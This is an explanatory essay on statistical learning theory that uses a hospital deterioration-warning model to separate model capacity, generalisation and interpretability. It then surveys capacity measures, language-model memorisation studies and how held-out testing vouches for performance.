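# Model capacity, generalisation and interpretability as three separate properties

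## What capacity, generalisation and interpretability each mean

A predictive model is a rule that takes facts about a case and returns a guess about an outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or whether it will rain tomorrow. To build most modern models, someone chooses a general form of rule, and a computer adjusts the details until the rule fits past cases. People then apply it to new ones. Capacity is how wide a variety of patterns the method could have fitted. Generalisation is how well the model does on new cases, and interpretability is how far people can correctly work out how it reaches its outputs. These properties have no necessary connection. People often confuse them in the belief that a simple model is both clearer and more accurate, which is true often enough to be tempting.

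### One prediction problem

*Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes a model designed to give staff some hours' warning before a patient on an ordinary hospital ward suddenly gets worse. It takes 97 inputs, including age, heart rate, blood tests and nurses' records, and returns a score for the risk that the patient will die on the ward or move to intensive care within 24 hours. The team trained it on 901,491 admissions to seven hospitals using gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. They compared it with three older scores: the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS), which a nurse can work out by hand; the National Early Warning Score (NEWS); and eCARTv2, a logistic regression, meaning a weighted sum of inputs converted into a probability.

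The hospital records come from a data-generating process, which is whatever in the world produces the inputs and outcomes that end up as data. On a ward this includes the illnesses, the nurses' habits of measurement and the doctors' decisions about whom to move. Nobody can write such a process down, so statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when learning from examples works, treats it as an unknown probability distribution over pairs of inputs and outcomes. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the standard definitions in these terms. The central assumption is independent sampling, which means that every case, old or new, is a separate draw from the same distribution.

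Write *h* for the fitted model, the single function that the method returns after seeing the training data. Write *x* for a patient's inputs and *y* for what in fact happened. For a yes-or-no prediction, the definitions are:

- Training error, E(*h*): the share of training cases in which *h*(*x*) differs from *y*.
- True risk, R(*h*): the probability that *h*(*x*) differs from *y* for a new case from the same process.
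- Generalisation gap: the absolute difference between R(*h*) and E(*h*).

People can compute E(*h*) from the training data, but they have to estimate R(*h*) on cases kept out of training, because the distribution is unknown.

Hospital data fit poorly with the assumption that observations are independent draws from one distribution. Patients in the larger test group had a median of 46 observations per stay, and readings from the same person are hardly independent. Churpek and colleagues repeated their analysis with a resampling method that allows for this, and the results barely changed. The assumption that old and new patients come from the same distribution is harder to defend. Black patients made up 32% of the training admissions and 14% of the later ones, the share with sepsis rose from 27% to 36%, and one of the three test health systems had many more missing entries for some of the nursing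 records. Distribution shift occurs when the process that generated the training and test data differs from the one that generates the data a model receives in use. A true risk defined on the old process then doesn't measure the model's performance in use.

### A small gap and a low error

A rule that ignores all 97 inputs and predicts that no patient will ever go to intensive care has a training error of 3.6%, because 3.6% of admissions in the training hospitals included a transfer to intensive care. Its error is 3.3% in one test group and 3.0% in the other. The gap between training and test error is well under one percentage point, which would be a very good result for a serious model, but the rule missed all 57,789 transfers in the larger test group.

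The constant rule's error looks low only because transfers are rare. If half the cases ended in deterioration, as in the balanced sample that the eCARTv5 team made for training, the rule would be wrong half the time on both the training data and any new sample with the same balance. It would do no better than a coin toss, yet there would be no gap between the two errors, because a rule that never adjusts to the data cannot pick up chance patterns in them. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out more generally that the gap is only the difference between two errors, and that even the best function available to a learning method may be a bad one.

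A model with a sizeable gap can also predict well. A model that errs on none of its training cases and 4% of new ones is a better choice than one that errs on 9% of both, even though only the first has a gap. The gap measures how far the training error is from the true risk, but the true risk itself matters more when choosing a model.

When outcomes are rare, counting errors is a poor way to measure even the true risk, so medical researchers commonly report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen reading with a deterioration to follow gets a higher score than a randomly chosen reading without one. Random guessing and any constant rule both give 0.5. On 1,769,461 admissions to hospitals outside the training set, MEWS reached 0.704, NEWS 0.766, the logistic regression 0.775 and the boosted trees 0.834. Even the best of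 these is modest in absolute terms. At its moderate alert threshold, eCARTv5 detected about half of the deteriorations, and only 9 in 100 of its alerts were correct.

### Two uses of "overfitting"

Overfitting has two meanings in current research. It usually means that a model goes wrong by learning its training data too closely. The lectures *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) instead define it as "fitting the noise", and then examine when this is harmful and when it is benign. Noise is the part of an outcome that the inputs cannot account for. For example, a patient with perfect readings may still collapse. A model that reproduces that patient's outcome has fitted noise, whatever it predicts for other patients.

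The older and more common meaning of "overfitting" includes bad prediction. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, quotes a dictionary definition on which an overfitted analysis may fail to predict future observations, and observes that "benign overfitting" makes no sense under that definition. Curth also notes that the literature on benign overfitting tends to use "overfitting" interchangeably with "interpolation", which means fitting every training example exactly, including noise. Curth proposes the term "benign interpolation" for cases where a model fits its training data exactly and still predicts well. Sterkenburg and colleagues adopt the same term.

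This disagreement is about more than words, because fitting noise and predicting badly are different problems, and either can happen without the other. Curth simulated 100 training examples with five inputs each and fitted them with the nearest-neighbour method, which predicts the outcome of a new case by averaging the outcomes of the *k* most similar training cases. With *k* = 1 the method copies the outcome of the closest case, so it fits the training data exactly. Even when Curth set the noise to zero, *k* = 1 predicted new cases worse than averaging over a moderate number of neighbours did. The closest case is usually some distance away, so its outcome, though accurate, belongs to a different input. Some random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, fit noise with little harm because they copy the outcome at each training point but behave elsewhere as if they averaged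 over several neighbours.

The term "overfitting" is best reserved for fitting chance features of the training data in a way that makes predictions on new cases worse. In Curth's noiseless simulation, the chance feature is which cases happened to be in the sample. A perfect training score is a reason to check for overfitting, and that check requires new cases.

### What each property belongs to

The fitted function alone does not determine capacity, generalisation or interpretability. Much confusion about these properties comes from treating each of them as a feature of "the model".

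| Property | What it belongs to | What can change it while the fitted model stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | A model class, or a whole training procedure | Treating the same function as a member of a wider class |
| Generalisation | A fitted model together with a data-generating process | Moving the model to another hospital |
| Interpretability | A fitted model together with a reader | Giving the model to a reader with different knowledge |

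A model class is the set of all functions that a learning method could return, such as all straight lines. Its capacity is how wide a variety of data patterns it can fit, and mathematicians have several formal measures of this. A particular straight line has no capacity of its own, because it belongs both to the class of straight lines, which is rigid, and to the class of all polynomials, which can pass through any finite set of points with distinct inputs. A training procedure can also be said to have a capacity, since it may never reach some of the functions in its class. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that a class of low capacity need not consist of simple functions. For example, a class might contain only two enormous tree models, with every detail of both fixed before the method sees any data. There are four ways to label two patients as "will worsen" or "will not", and this class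 can produce at most two of them, so its capacity is tiny even though both trees are complex.

Generalisation is relative to a data-generating process. The same eCARTv5 trees, unaltered between health systems, reached an AUROC of 0.861 in one test system, 0.872 in another and 0.807 in the third. In the third system, the logistic regression scored slightly higher, at 0.812. The trees led in every individual hospital, however, so the reversal may be an effect of pooling hospitals together.

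Interpretability depends on the reader. *GFGE* (2026), a paper on methods for explaining AI systems, defines it as the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding from a model or other object, and adds that this depends on the observer's task and background knowledge. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, define it mathematically, relative to a target reader *h*, who may be an expert, a group of people or another AI system. (This *h* is different from the fitted model *h* above.) The reader's understanding should also be correct, because people can easily feel they understand a model when they don't. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, recall an experiment by Soyer and Hogarth in which academic economists drew faulty inferences from a linear regression with a single variable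 and did not notice, which suggests that being small is not enough to make a model interpretable.

None of the three properties entails another. Capacity describes a model class without reference to any ward or reader, so it cannot settle how well a fitted model will do on a particular ward or whether a particular reader can follow it. The constant rule comes from a class with a single member and anyone can understand it, but it is useless. The AUROC of eCARTv5 in a given hospital is the same whether or not anybody there understands boosted trees. A nurse may recompute MEWS on paper without error and learn exactly how it reaches its total, but this does not show how often the total will be a good guide. MEWS was the weakest of the four scores.

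The one real link between capacity and generalisation is a theorem at the core of the classical theory. If the cases are independent draws and there are enough of them for the capacity of the class, the generalisation gap is very probably small, whatever the distribution. This is the well-founded part of the belief in simple models. But a small gap doesn't ensure good predictions, since the constant rule has one too. A class of high capacity lacks the guarantee, but a model from it may still predict well.

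No comparable theorem connects interpretability to capacity or generalisation. Barbiero and colleagues argue that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability comes from how people design models, and they report that language models built to satisfy their conditions for interpretability match equivalent opaque ones. Those conditions assume an idealised reader with a fixed vocabulary of concepts and limited computing power, so the result leaves open how much an actual person would understand. It is still evidence against the claim that a model must give up accuracy to meet such conditions.

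### The trouble with "simple"

Why do the three seem to belong together? Largely because one word covers several ideas. The common line of thought runs roughly as follows:

1. Simple models are less likely to overfit, so they predict new cases better.
2. Simple models are easier to understand.
3. Therefore the model that is easier to understand will also predict better.

The ward data support neither the conclusion nor its opposite as a general rule. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 patient encounters. eCARTv5, which uses trees with 97 inputs, came first with an AUROC of 0.895. NEWS, a score without machine learning that a nurse can add up by hand, had an AUROC of 0.831 and was second best at both alert thresholds in the study.

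The argument also has a logical fault that more favourable data would not fix, because "simple" may mean different things in its two premises. Dubova and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "parsimony" that scientists often use interchangeably. Under parsimony by constraints, the more parsimonious model is the less flexible one, meaning that it could accommodate fewer distinct patterns in the data. In their example of an untested drug, a model on which the drug has no effect allows for one kind of result, whereas a model on which it may have any effect, good or bad and of any size, can accommodate any trial result. Under parsimony by components, the more parsimonious model has fewer meaningful parts, such as variables, causes or mechanisms. Their example is Chomsky's universal grammar, which proposes a small number of rules behind all human languages and so has fewer components than a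 rival account with separate rules for different languages.

The first premise depends on parsimony by constraints, which means low capacity. The second depends on something closer to parsimony by components, because a reader has to keep track of the parts. Even parsimony by components is only loosely linked to interpretability. Dubova and colleagues mention a computational model of working memory with thousands of artificial neurons, which is hard to follow neuron by neuron but makes sense to a scientist who thinks in terms of brain areas.

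In everyday statistics the two kinds of parsimony usually occur together, which helps to explain why people confuse them. Adding an input variable to a regression gives the model another part and another coefficient that can adjust to the data, so the model can fit more patterns. Uncertainty about the parts has a similar effect. Climate models contain many structural hypotheses that scientists disagree about, so a given model can be consistent with many outcomes.

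A theory with many components can still be tightly constrained if those components are neither adjustable nor in doubt. Dubova and colleagues give the example of quantum electrodynamics, the physical theory of how light and matter interact. It has many components, but its predictions are extremely precise, and physicists could not quietly adjust a component to absorb a measurement that disagreed with them. The theory is therefore about as parsimonious as a theory can be when judged by its constraints, even though it is complex when judged by its components.

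By contrast, a nonlinear model with a single adjustable parameter can produce anything from a straight trend to the outline of an elephant. Sterkenburg and colleagues give a cleaner mathematical example, the family of curves sin(α*x*), where α is the only parameter. As α increases, the wave oscillates faster. Any number of cases can be placed on the *x*-axis so that, for every way of dividing them into two groups, some value of α gives a wave whose sign matches the division. The family therefore has unlimited capacity, but knowing α to many decimal places would give most readers very little idea of what the curve does.

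Dubova and colleagues point out that it is often unclear whether to judge parsimony before or after fitting, and whether to judge a whole class of models or a single instance of it. While the ward model, eCARTv5, was being trained, its boosted trees could adjust to a great many patterns. The finished version that went out to the 21 test hospitals was fixed and gave one score for each set of inputs. It was then as inflexible as MEWS, even though it still had 97 inputs and all its trees.

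## How to measure a model's capacity

The most common way to measure capacity is to count parameters, the numbers that a training method adjusts to fit the data. Engineers have long designed models with this count in mind. In 1989, for example, LeCun and colleagues built a neural network to read handwritten digits and tried to give it as few free parameters as they could without losing too much computational power (quoted in Sterkenburg, 2026, *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*). The count works well for some families of models. A straight line has two parameters and a quadratic curve has three, and quadratics can fit every pattern that lines can and more.

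But a model's parameter count depends on how the model is written. The formula *y* = *ax* + *d* has two parameters. Replacing *a* with *b* + *c* gives three, yet the new formula describes the same lines.

Parameters also differ in how much they help a model fit its training data. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, trained decision trees on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Adding leaves, the end points where a tree stores its predictions, lets a single tree fit finer details of the training data until every leaf holds images of only one kind and the tree is fully grown. Averaging many fully grown trees multiplies the number of leaves, but the average cannot fit the training data any better than one such tree. The nearest-neighbour method has no fitted parameters to count.

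### Shattering and the VC dimension

It is better to measure directly which patterns a class can fit. There are 2^*m* ways to label *m* cases "yes" or "no", regardless of their real outcomes. A class shatters the set of cases if, for each labelling, it contains a function that produces that labelling. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. If the class shatters sets of every size, its VC dimension is infinite.

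A straight line in the plane can label every point on one side "yes" and every point on the other side "no". Three points that form a triangle have 2³ = 8 possible labellings. Two of these give all three points the same label, and any line that misses the triangle can produce them. The other six give one point a different label from the other two, and a line can always separate one corner of a triangle from the other two. Lines therefore shatter these three points, so their VC dimension is at least three.

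Any four points have at least one labelling that no line can separate. If the points are the corners of a square, or of any four-sided figure without a dent, no line can separate one diagonal pair labelled "yes" from the other labelled "no", because the diagonals cross and so cannot lie on opposite sides of a line. Otherwise, one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, or on its edge. If that point is labelled "no" and the corners "yes", no line works, because any side of a line that contains all three corners also contains the whole triangle. The VC dimension of lines in the plane is three.

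*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that separating a set of points under one labelling is not shattering, which requires separating the same points under every labelling. We can, however, choose whichever points are most convenient.

With *d* inputs instead of two, the same kind of rule (a weighted sum with a cut-off) has VC dimension *d* + 1. A rule of this kind using the 97 inputs of the ward model would have VC dimension 98, which is also its number of parameters: 97 weights and the cut-off. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) points out that this match does not hold in general, and gives the one-parameter sine waves from the previous section as the counterexample. This class, sign(sin(*ax*)), labels a case at *x* "yes" if the wave is above zero there and "no" if it is below. Put two cases at *x* = 0.1 and *x* = 0.01. Four values of *a* then give all four labellings:

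| *a* | Wave at *x* = 0.1 | Wave at *x* = 0.01 | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| π | sin(0.1π) > 0 | sin(0.01π) > 0 | yes, yes |
| 11π | sin(1.1π) < 0 | sin(0.11π) > 0 | no, yes |
| 101π | sin(10.1π) > 0 | sin(1.01π) < 0 | yes, no |
| 111π | sin(11.1π) < 0 | sin(1.11π) < 0 | no, no |

The same trick works for any number of cases. Put them at 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, down to 10^−*m*. For each case *i*, let *c*ᵢ be 1 if the label should be "no" and 0 if it should be "yes". Then choose

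*a* = π(1 + 10*c*₁ + 100*c*₂ + … + 10^*m* *c*ₘ).

Checking case *j* means multiplying *a* by 10^−*j*. The terms for later cases become multiples of 10π, which are whole turns of the wave and don't affect the sign. The term for case *j* becomes π if the label should be "no", which flips the sign. The remaining terms add up to more than zero and less than π/9, too little to change the sign. Every case gets the right label, so the class shatters sets of every size and its VC dimension is infinite.

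Whether sine waves can match every labelling of a finite set of points depends on how the points are spaced, so Sterkenburg and the lecture notes *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) go too far in describing them as able to do so for any finite set. *Structure of universal formulas* (2023) gives a counterexample with five evenly spaced points and the labels yes, yes, yes, no, yes. For any three neighbouring points, the wave's heights at the outer two add up to a fixed multiple of its height at the middle one, because sin(*u* − *v*) + sin(*u* + *v*) = 2cos(*v*)sin(*u*). The first three labels require that multiple to be positive and the last three require it to be negative, so no sine wave can match all five.

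The VC dimension does not depend on how the class is written down, and it has a provable link to the generalisation gap. But it describes the most favourable arrangement of points. On evenly spaced inputs, such as a hospital's hourly readings, the sine waves are less flexible than their infinite VC dimension suggests.

A finite VC dimension also means little until we compare it with the amount of data. The number of possible labellings doubles with every new case, but the Sauer–Shelah lemma shows that, once the sample is larger than the VC dimension, the number a class can produce grows no faster than a polynomial. For lines in the plane, the lemma allows at most 176 of the 1,024 labellings of ten points, and at most 166,751 of the roughly 10³⁰ labellings of 100 points. The weighted sum with 97 inputs could match any pattern of outcomes in a suitable sample of 98 patients, so we would learn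 nothing from a perfect fit there. For the 901,491 admissions in the ward model's training data, the same class can match only a tiny fraction of the possible patterns.

### Random labels and training procedures

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit random labels on the cases actually at hand. Toss a fair coin for each of the *n* cases and write σᵢ = +1 or −1 for the result. Find the function in the class that agrees best with the tosses, and average its score over all possible tosses:

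R̂ = average over σ of the maximum over *h* of (1/*n*) Σ σᵢ*h*(*x*ᵢ),

where *h* also answers +1 or −1. The score is the share of labels right minus the share wrong. A class that shatters the sample gets 1, and a class with only one function gets 0.

A line can perfectly separate 14 of the 16 possible labellings of a square's four corners. On the two diagonal labellings, the best line gets three of four corners right, which gives a score of 0.5 (the fraction right minus the fraction wrong). The Rademacher complexity is the average best score over all labellings, (14 + 2 × 0.5)/16, or about 0.94. If the four points stand in a row instead, a line can perfectly separate only eight labellings, and the complexity drops to 0.75. The VC dimension is three in both cases. Rademacher complexity also falls with more data. For a class containing only the rules "always yes" and "always no", it is 0.375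 on four points and about 0.08 on a hundred.

This makes Rademacher complexity more informative than VC dimension for someone who has a sample. Its main practical drawback is that nobody can search all the functions of a large neural network for the best one. It can also miss differences that matter. Curth and colleagues cite earlier work in which a random forest's Rademacher complexity was no lower than a single tree's, so the measure could not explain why forests predict better.

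Rademacher complexity also covers the whole class, including functions that training would never find. Effective model complexity, which Nakkiran and colleagues proposed, measures the training procedure instead. It is the largest number of examples, drawn from a stated source of inputs and labels, on which the procedure brings the average training error down to about zero. For example, a straight line fitted to numerical outcomes by least squares passes exactly through any two points with different inputs but almost never through three noisy ones, so the effective model complexity is two. Adding a penalty for steep slopes is a form of regularisation, which gives up some fit to the training data in exchange for a lower complexity penalty. The class still contains the line through both points, but the procedure no longer chooses it, so the effective model complexity falls to one.

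This measure is the right one for judging whether a particular procedure could have memorised a particular dataset. Finding it takes a lot of computation because the model must be retrained on larger and larger samples, and the result depends on the length of training, the error allowed and the kind of labels. The measure also cannot distinguish between procedures that fit everything. For example, the nearest-neighbour method with *k* = 1 fits any number of distinct cases, and so does an average of trees if each tree can grow until it fits every case.

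### Effective parameters

The effective number of parameters can distinguish between such methods. It applies to smoothers, which are models that predict by taking a weighted average or other weighted sum of the outcomes in the training data. Nearest neighbours, linear regression and decision trees all belong here. For a case *x*, a smoother predicts Σ *s*ᵢ(*x*)*y*ᵢ, where *s*ᵢ(*x*) is the weight on training outcome *y*ᵢ. Curth and colleagues define the effective number of parameters as

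*p* = *n* × the average, over a chosen set of inputs, of Σ *s*ᵢ(*x*)².

The weights are squared because of how noise in the outcomes affects the variance of a prediction. If every outcome has independent noise of the same size and the weights are fixed, the variance of the prediction is the variance of the noise times Σ *s*ᵢ(*x*)². A model that puts all its weight on one outcome passes on all of that outcome's noise, while one that spreads the weight averages much of the noise away. In ordinary linear regression with fewer parameters than cases, applying the formula to the training inputs gives the number of parameters.

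The nearest-neighbour method gives each of *k* neighbours a weight of 1/*k*. The squares of these weights add up to 1/*k*, so with *n* training cases the effective number of parameters is *n*/*k*. With 100 training cases, copying the nearest one uses 100 effective parameters, averaging the nearest ten uses 10, and averaging all of them uses 1.

The effective number depends on the inputs at which it is measured. For example, suppose two fully grown trees, each with one training case in every leaf, are averaged. At a training input, both trees return that case's own outcome, so the effective number is 100, the same as for one tree. At a new input, the trees may return the outcomes of two different cases. Each case then has a weight of ½, the squared weights add up to ½, and the effective number is 50, half that of one tree, although there are twice as many leaves. Curth and colleagues found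 the same pattern in their experiments with digits, where the effective number on new images rose with more leaves in each tree and fell with more trees.

Someone choosing between smoothers should therefore compute this number on new inputs. But it measures sensitivity to noise, so a low value may simply mean that the model averages away real differences between patients. Trees use the outcomes to choose their weights, so the variance argument holds only roughly for them. Curth and colleagues deliberately left deep neural networks out of their study.

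### Description length

Another approach is to measure complexity in bits. Suppose a hospital wants to send the yes-or-no outcomes of 1,000 patients to someone who already has their readings. Without a model, this takes 1,000 bits, one per outcome. With a model, the hospital can send the model first and then the corrections to its predictions. If the model gave probability *q* to the actual outcome, correcting that prediction takes −log₂ *q* bits, which is one bit at *q* = 0.5 and about 0.04 bits at *q* = 0.97. A more complex model takes more bits to send but shortens the corrections. The description length is the total number of bits for the model and the corrections.

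This measure accounts for the infinite capacity of the sine waves, which comes from the infinite precision of *a*. The construction above writes one decimal digit into *a* for every case, so the single parameter holds the entire list of labels. If a computer stores *a* in 16 bits, there are at most 65,536 different waves. Shattering *m* points takes 2^*m* functions, so these waves can shatter at most 16 points.

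Description length is useful for measuring how much a model has stored, but it depends on the code used to describe the model. A model with a short description in one programming language may have a long one in another. There is also no general way to compute the length of the shortest possible description, so researchers use the best compression method they have and treat the result as an estimate.

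### How much language models memorise

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) uses description length to test whether large language models keep a copy of their training data. It defines a model as having memorised a text to the extent that having the model lets one encode the text in fewer bits. Memorisation is hard to measure on ordinary text, because a good model also shortens the encoding of texts it has never seen. For example, it may correctly complete a sum it has never seen because it can do arithmetic.

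The team therefore trained models on random sequences, where there is nothing to learn except the sequences. Each token was one of 2,048 possibilities, or 11 bits, so a sequence of 64 tokens held 704 bits. If a trained model can encode such a sequence in 100 bits, it has memorised the other 604. The team added up the memorised bits across the dataset, and enlarged the dataset until the total stopped rising. For models of roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters, the total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision was not used for memorising.

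Other measurements are lower. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, taught small transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models) random facts made of a subject, a relation and an object. The smallest networks they found that could recall every fact stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on sets of 1,560 facts or more. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) studied LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters trained on top of a frozen model. It reports 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter on a small base model, depending on the length of training. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured only 0.785 bits per parameter when small transformers learned random labels.

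The studies differ in their data, networks and training, so it is hard to say what accounts for the spread, but training is certainly part of it. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the size of the training steps and the number of examples in each, the network width they needed grew roughly as the number of facts to the power 0.75. When they also tuned several other settings, the width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. All these figures are best read as lower limits on what the networks could hold.

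Song and Ye also found that the ratio of the information in a random dataset to the network's estimated capacity was enough to predict how long memorising would take. On their fitted curve, a dataset that fills a tenth of the capacity takes about 37 passes through the data to memorise, and one that fills half takes about 3,100. But a network with room to memorise does not always do so. When the same kind of network learned division in clock arithmetic, some models with far more capacity than they needed to store the training answers got unseen problems right as soon as they got the training ones right.

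A large language model's capacity is far smaller than its training data. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters whose training text takes up about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could hold 3.6 gigabytes, about one two-thousandth of the text's size. This estimate extrapolates from networks hundreds of times smaller. Text also compresses well, but even with tenfold compression, the model could hold only about half a percent of it.

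Tests on real text also find that models memorise only a small share of it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, gave OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, the first 50 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training set. It reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for 0.74% of them. For matched passages from after its training, the rate was 0.04%. This comparison is essential because a model can predict some text without having trained on it. With continuations of only ten tokens, the rates were 7.54% and 1.84%, so such text made up about a quarter of the apparent memorisation.

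Morris and colleagues argue that producing a text does not prove that a model memorised it. In their experiments with large training sets free of duplicates, models completed unseen passages about as often as training passages. Cooper and colleagues reply that extraction is good evidence when the rate for training text clearly exceeds the rate for matched unseen text, as it does for the 50-token passages. They seem to be right, and their comparison accounts for text that a model can produce without having memorised it.

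The share of text that a model reproduces is a poor measure of capacity because it depends heavily on the training data. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) compared 20 open models. StarCoder, which was trained only on computer code, reproduced nearly 10%, while the rates for the first OLMo models were up to 100 times lower. Within a family, larger models memorised more, but memorisation grew more slowly than model size. OLMo 2 with 32 billion parameters reproduced 96,284 of the sampled passages, compared with 39,219 for the version with 1 billion.

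A low average is also a poor guide to how much of any one document a model has memorised. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on books from its training data, and counted a passage as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than any passage in a later book by the same author. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and almost nothing of *Killer Instinct*. Much of what it had memorised would be very hard to extract, since only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts.

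### Choosing a measure

1. Decide whether the question concerns a model class, a training procedure or the predictions of a fitted model. Use a parameter count only to compare members of one family that were trained in the same way, such as polynomials of different degrees.
2. If the answer must hold whatever the data look like, use the VC dimension. If that is infinite or far larger than the sample, estimate the Rademacher complexity on the cases at hand.
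3. To find out whether a procedure could have memorised its training set, estimate its effective model complexity on random labels. Keep the inputs, shuffle the outcomes, retrain with the same settings and see how many cases it can fit.
4. To compare smoothers, compute the effective number of parameters on new inputs.
5. For a language model, use random sequences to measure how many bits it can store. To learn whether it has stored a particular document, compare that document with similar text from after its training.
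6. Set the result against the amount of training data, and report the training settings along with it.

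## How to vouch for performance on new data

A model's performance on new cases can be vouched for in two main ways. One is to test the finished model on cases kept out of training. The other is to show, before training, that the model class is so limited that training error must be close to the true risk. Both use the same inequality, but the first requires no knowledge of the model's inner workings.

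### Testing on held-out cases

Training error is a biased estimate of true risk because the method chose the model for doing well on the training cases. A held-out test set avoids this problem. The evaluator sets aside *n* cases at random, trains on the rest, and then measures T(*h*), the share of held-out cases that the finished model *h* gets wrong.

Training ended before *h* met these cases, so each one is like a toss of a biased coin that lands on "wrong" with probability R(*h*), the true risk. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the share of wrong answers is likely to stray from that probability:

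P(|T(*h*) − R(*h*)| > ε) ≤ 2exp(−2*n*ε²).

To prove it, let *Z*ᵢ be 1 if case *i* is wrong and 0 if it is right. For any positive λ, T(*h*) exceeds R(*h*) by more than ε exactly when exp(λΣ(*Z*ᵢ − R(*h*))) exceeds exp(λ*n*ε). The probability that a positive random quantity exceeds a given level is at most its mean divided by that level. Because the cases are independent, the mean of exp(λΣ(*Z*ᵢ − R(*h*))) is the product of *n* means, one for each case, and Hoeffding showed that each is at most exp(λ²/8). The probability is therefore at most exp(*n*λ²/8 − λ*n*ε). This bound is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2*n*ε²). The same argument gives the same bound on the probability that T(*h*) falls below R(*h*) by more than ε, and adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2.

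Now set the right-hand side equal to δ, the chance of a misleading test that we are willing to accept, and solve for ε:

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2*n*).

With 10,000 test cases and δ = 0.05, this is √(3.69/20,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. A test error of 5% gives a 95% confidence interval of 3.6% to 6.4% for the true risk. Halving the width takes four times as many cases. The interval is wider than necessary, since exact binomial methods give at most about one point either way for the same number of cases. The 95% describes the procedure before anyone draws the test cases. Sterkenburg warns that it is not strictly the probability that the true risk lies in the particular interval a test produced.

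The formula contains only *n* and δ, so the width of the interval doesn't depend on the model's capacity or interpretability. The width is the same for MEWS, which a nurse can add up by hand, and for a neural network with billions of parameters that nobody understands.

Comparing several models on the same cases widens the interval, because the best score may be partly due to luck. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of *k* tests gives a misleading result is at most the sum of their separate chances, so limiting each model's chance to δ/*k* keeps the total within δ. With 1,000 models and 10,000 cases, ε becomes √(ln(40,000)/20,000), or about 2.3 points. Even a million models would raise it only to about 3 points, because ε depends on *k* only through its logarithm.

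### What the test requires

The interval is valid only under certain conditions, and the calculation itself gives no warning when one of them fails.

| Condition | Typical breach | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh cases | The same patient appears in the training and test data | Error is higher for patients absent from training |
| No leakage | An input records something that staff learned only after the outcome | The score is suspiciously high and falls once someone removes that input |
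| No unrecorded reuse | Developers adjust the model after each look at its test score | Gains on the old test set do not carry over to a new one from the same source |
| The same data-generating process in use | The model moves to another hospital | Error rises in use, while the old test score stays the same |

Leakage, where a model can use during evaluation information that it should not have, is common. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites work by Kapoor and Narayanan that found leakage in hundreds of machine-learning papers from many fields.

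Reusing a test set does the most damage when earlier scores shape later models. The figure of 2.3 points assumes that all 1,000 models were complete before anyone saw a score. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes a worst case in which someone who sees each score before building the next model can inflate the result by an amount that grows with √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of models and *n* the number of test cases. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no cases and 1,000 models guess at random. A developer reverses the answers of every model that scored below half, then takes a majority vote on each case. Every model now has a tiny advantage on these cases, and voting adds up the advantages. The combined model scores about 60% on the test but is still right only half the time on new cases. The usual precaution is to make all choices on a separate validation set and use the test set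 once, at the end.

Distribution shift is a different problem, because the test result may be correct for the old process. The mix of cases may change, as when a hospital starts to admit older patients. The relation between inputs and outcomes may also change, as when a new treatment makes the same blood result less dangerous. A model can also cause the shift. Sterkenburg quotes the philosopher Kevin Kelly's point that people act on predictions and so may change the distribution behind them. For example, if a ward alert leads to treatment that prevents a collapse, the records will show the alert as a false alarm.

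More test cases from the old process do not show how a model will perform when the data shift. Suppose a model's true error rate is 5% on the old process, but one in ten cases in use involves a kind of patient that process never produced. The error rate in use could be anywhere from 4.5% to 14.5%, depending on how the model handles those patients. A larger test set from the old process would only give a more precise estimate of the 5%. Evidence about the new setting has to come from cases collected there or from knowledge of how the model works, since models with the same test score may perform differently in use.

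### Rebuilt image benchmarks

Researchers had worried for years that their field was overfitting to its shared test sets. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images that had been in heavy use for almost a decade (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%.

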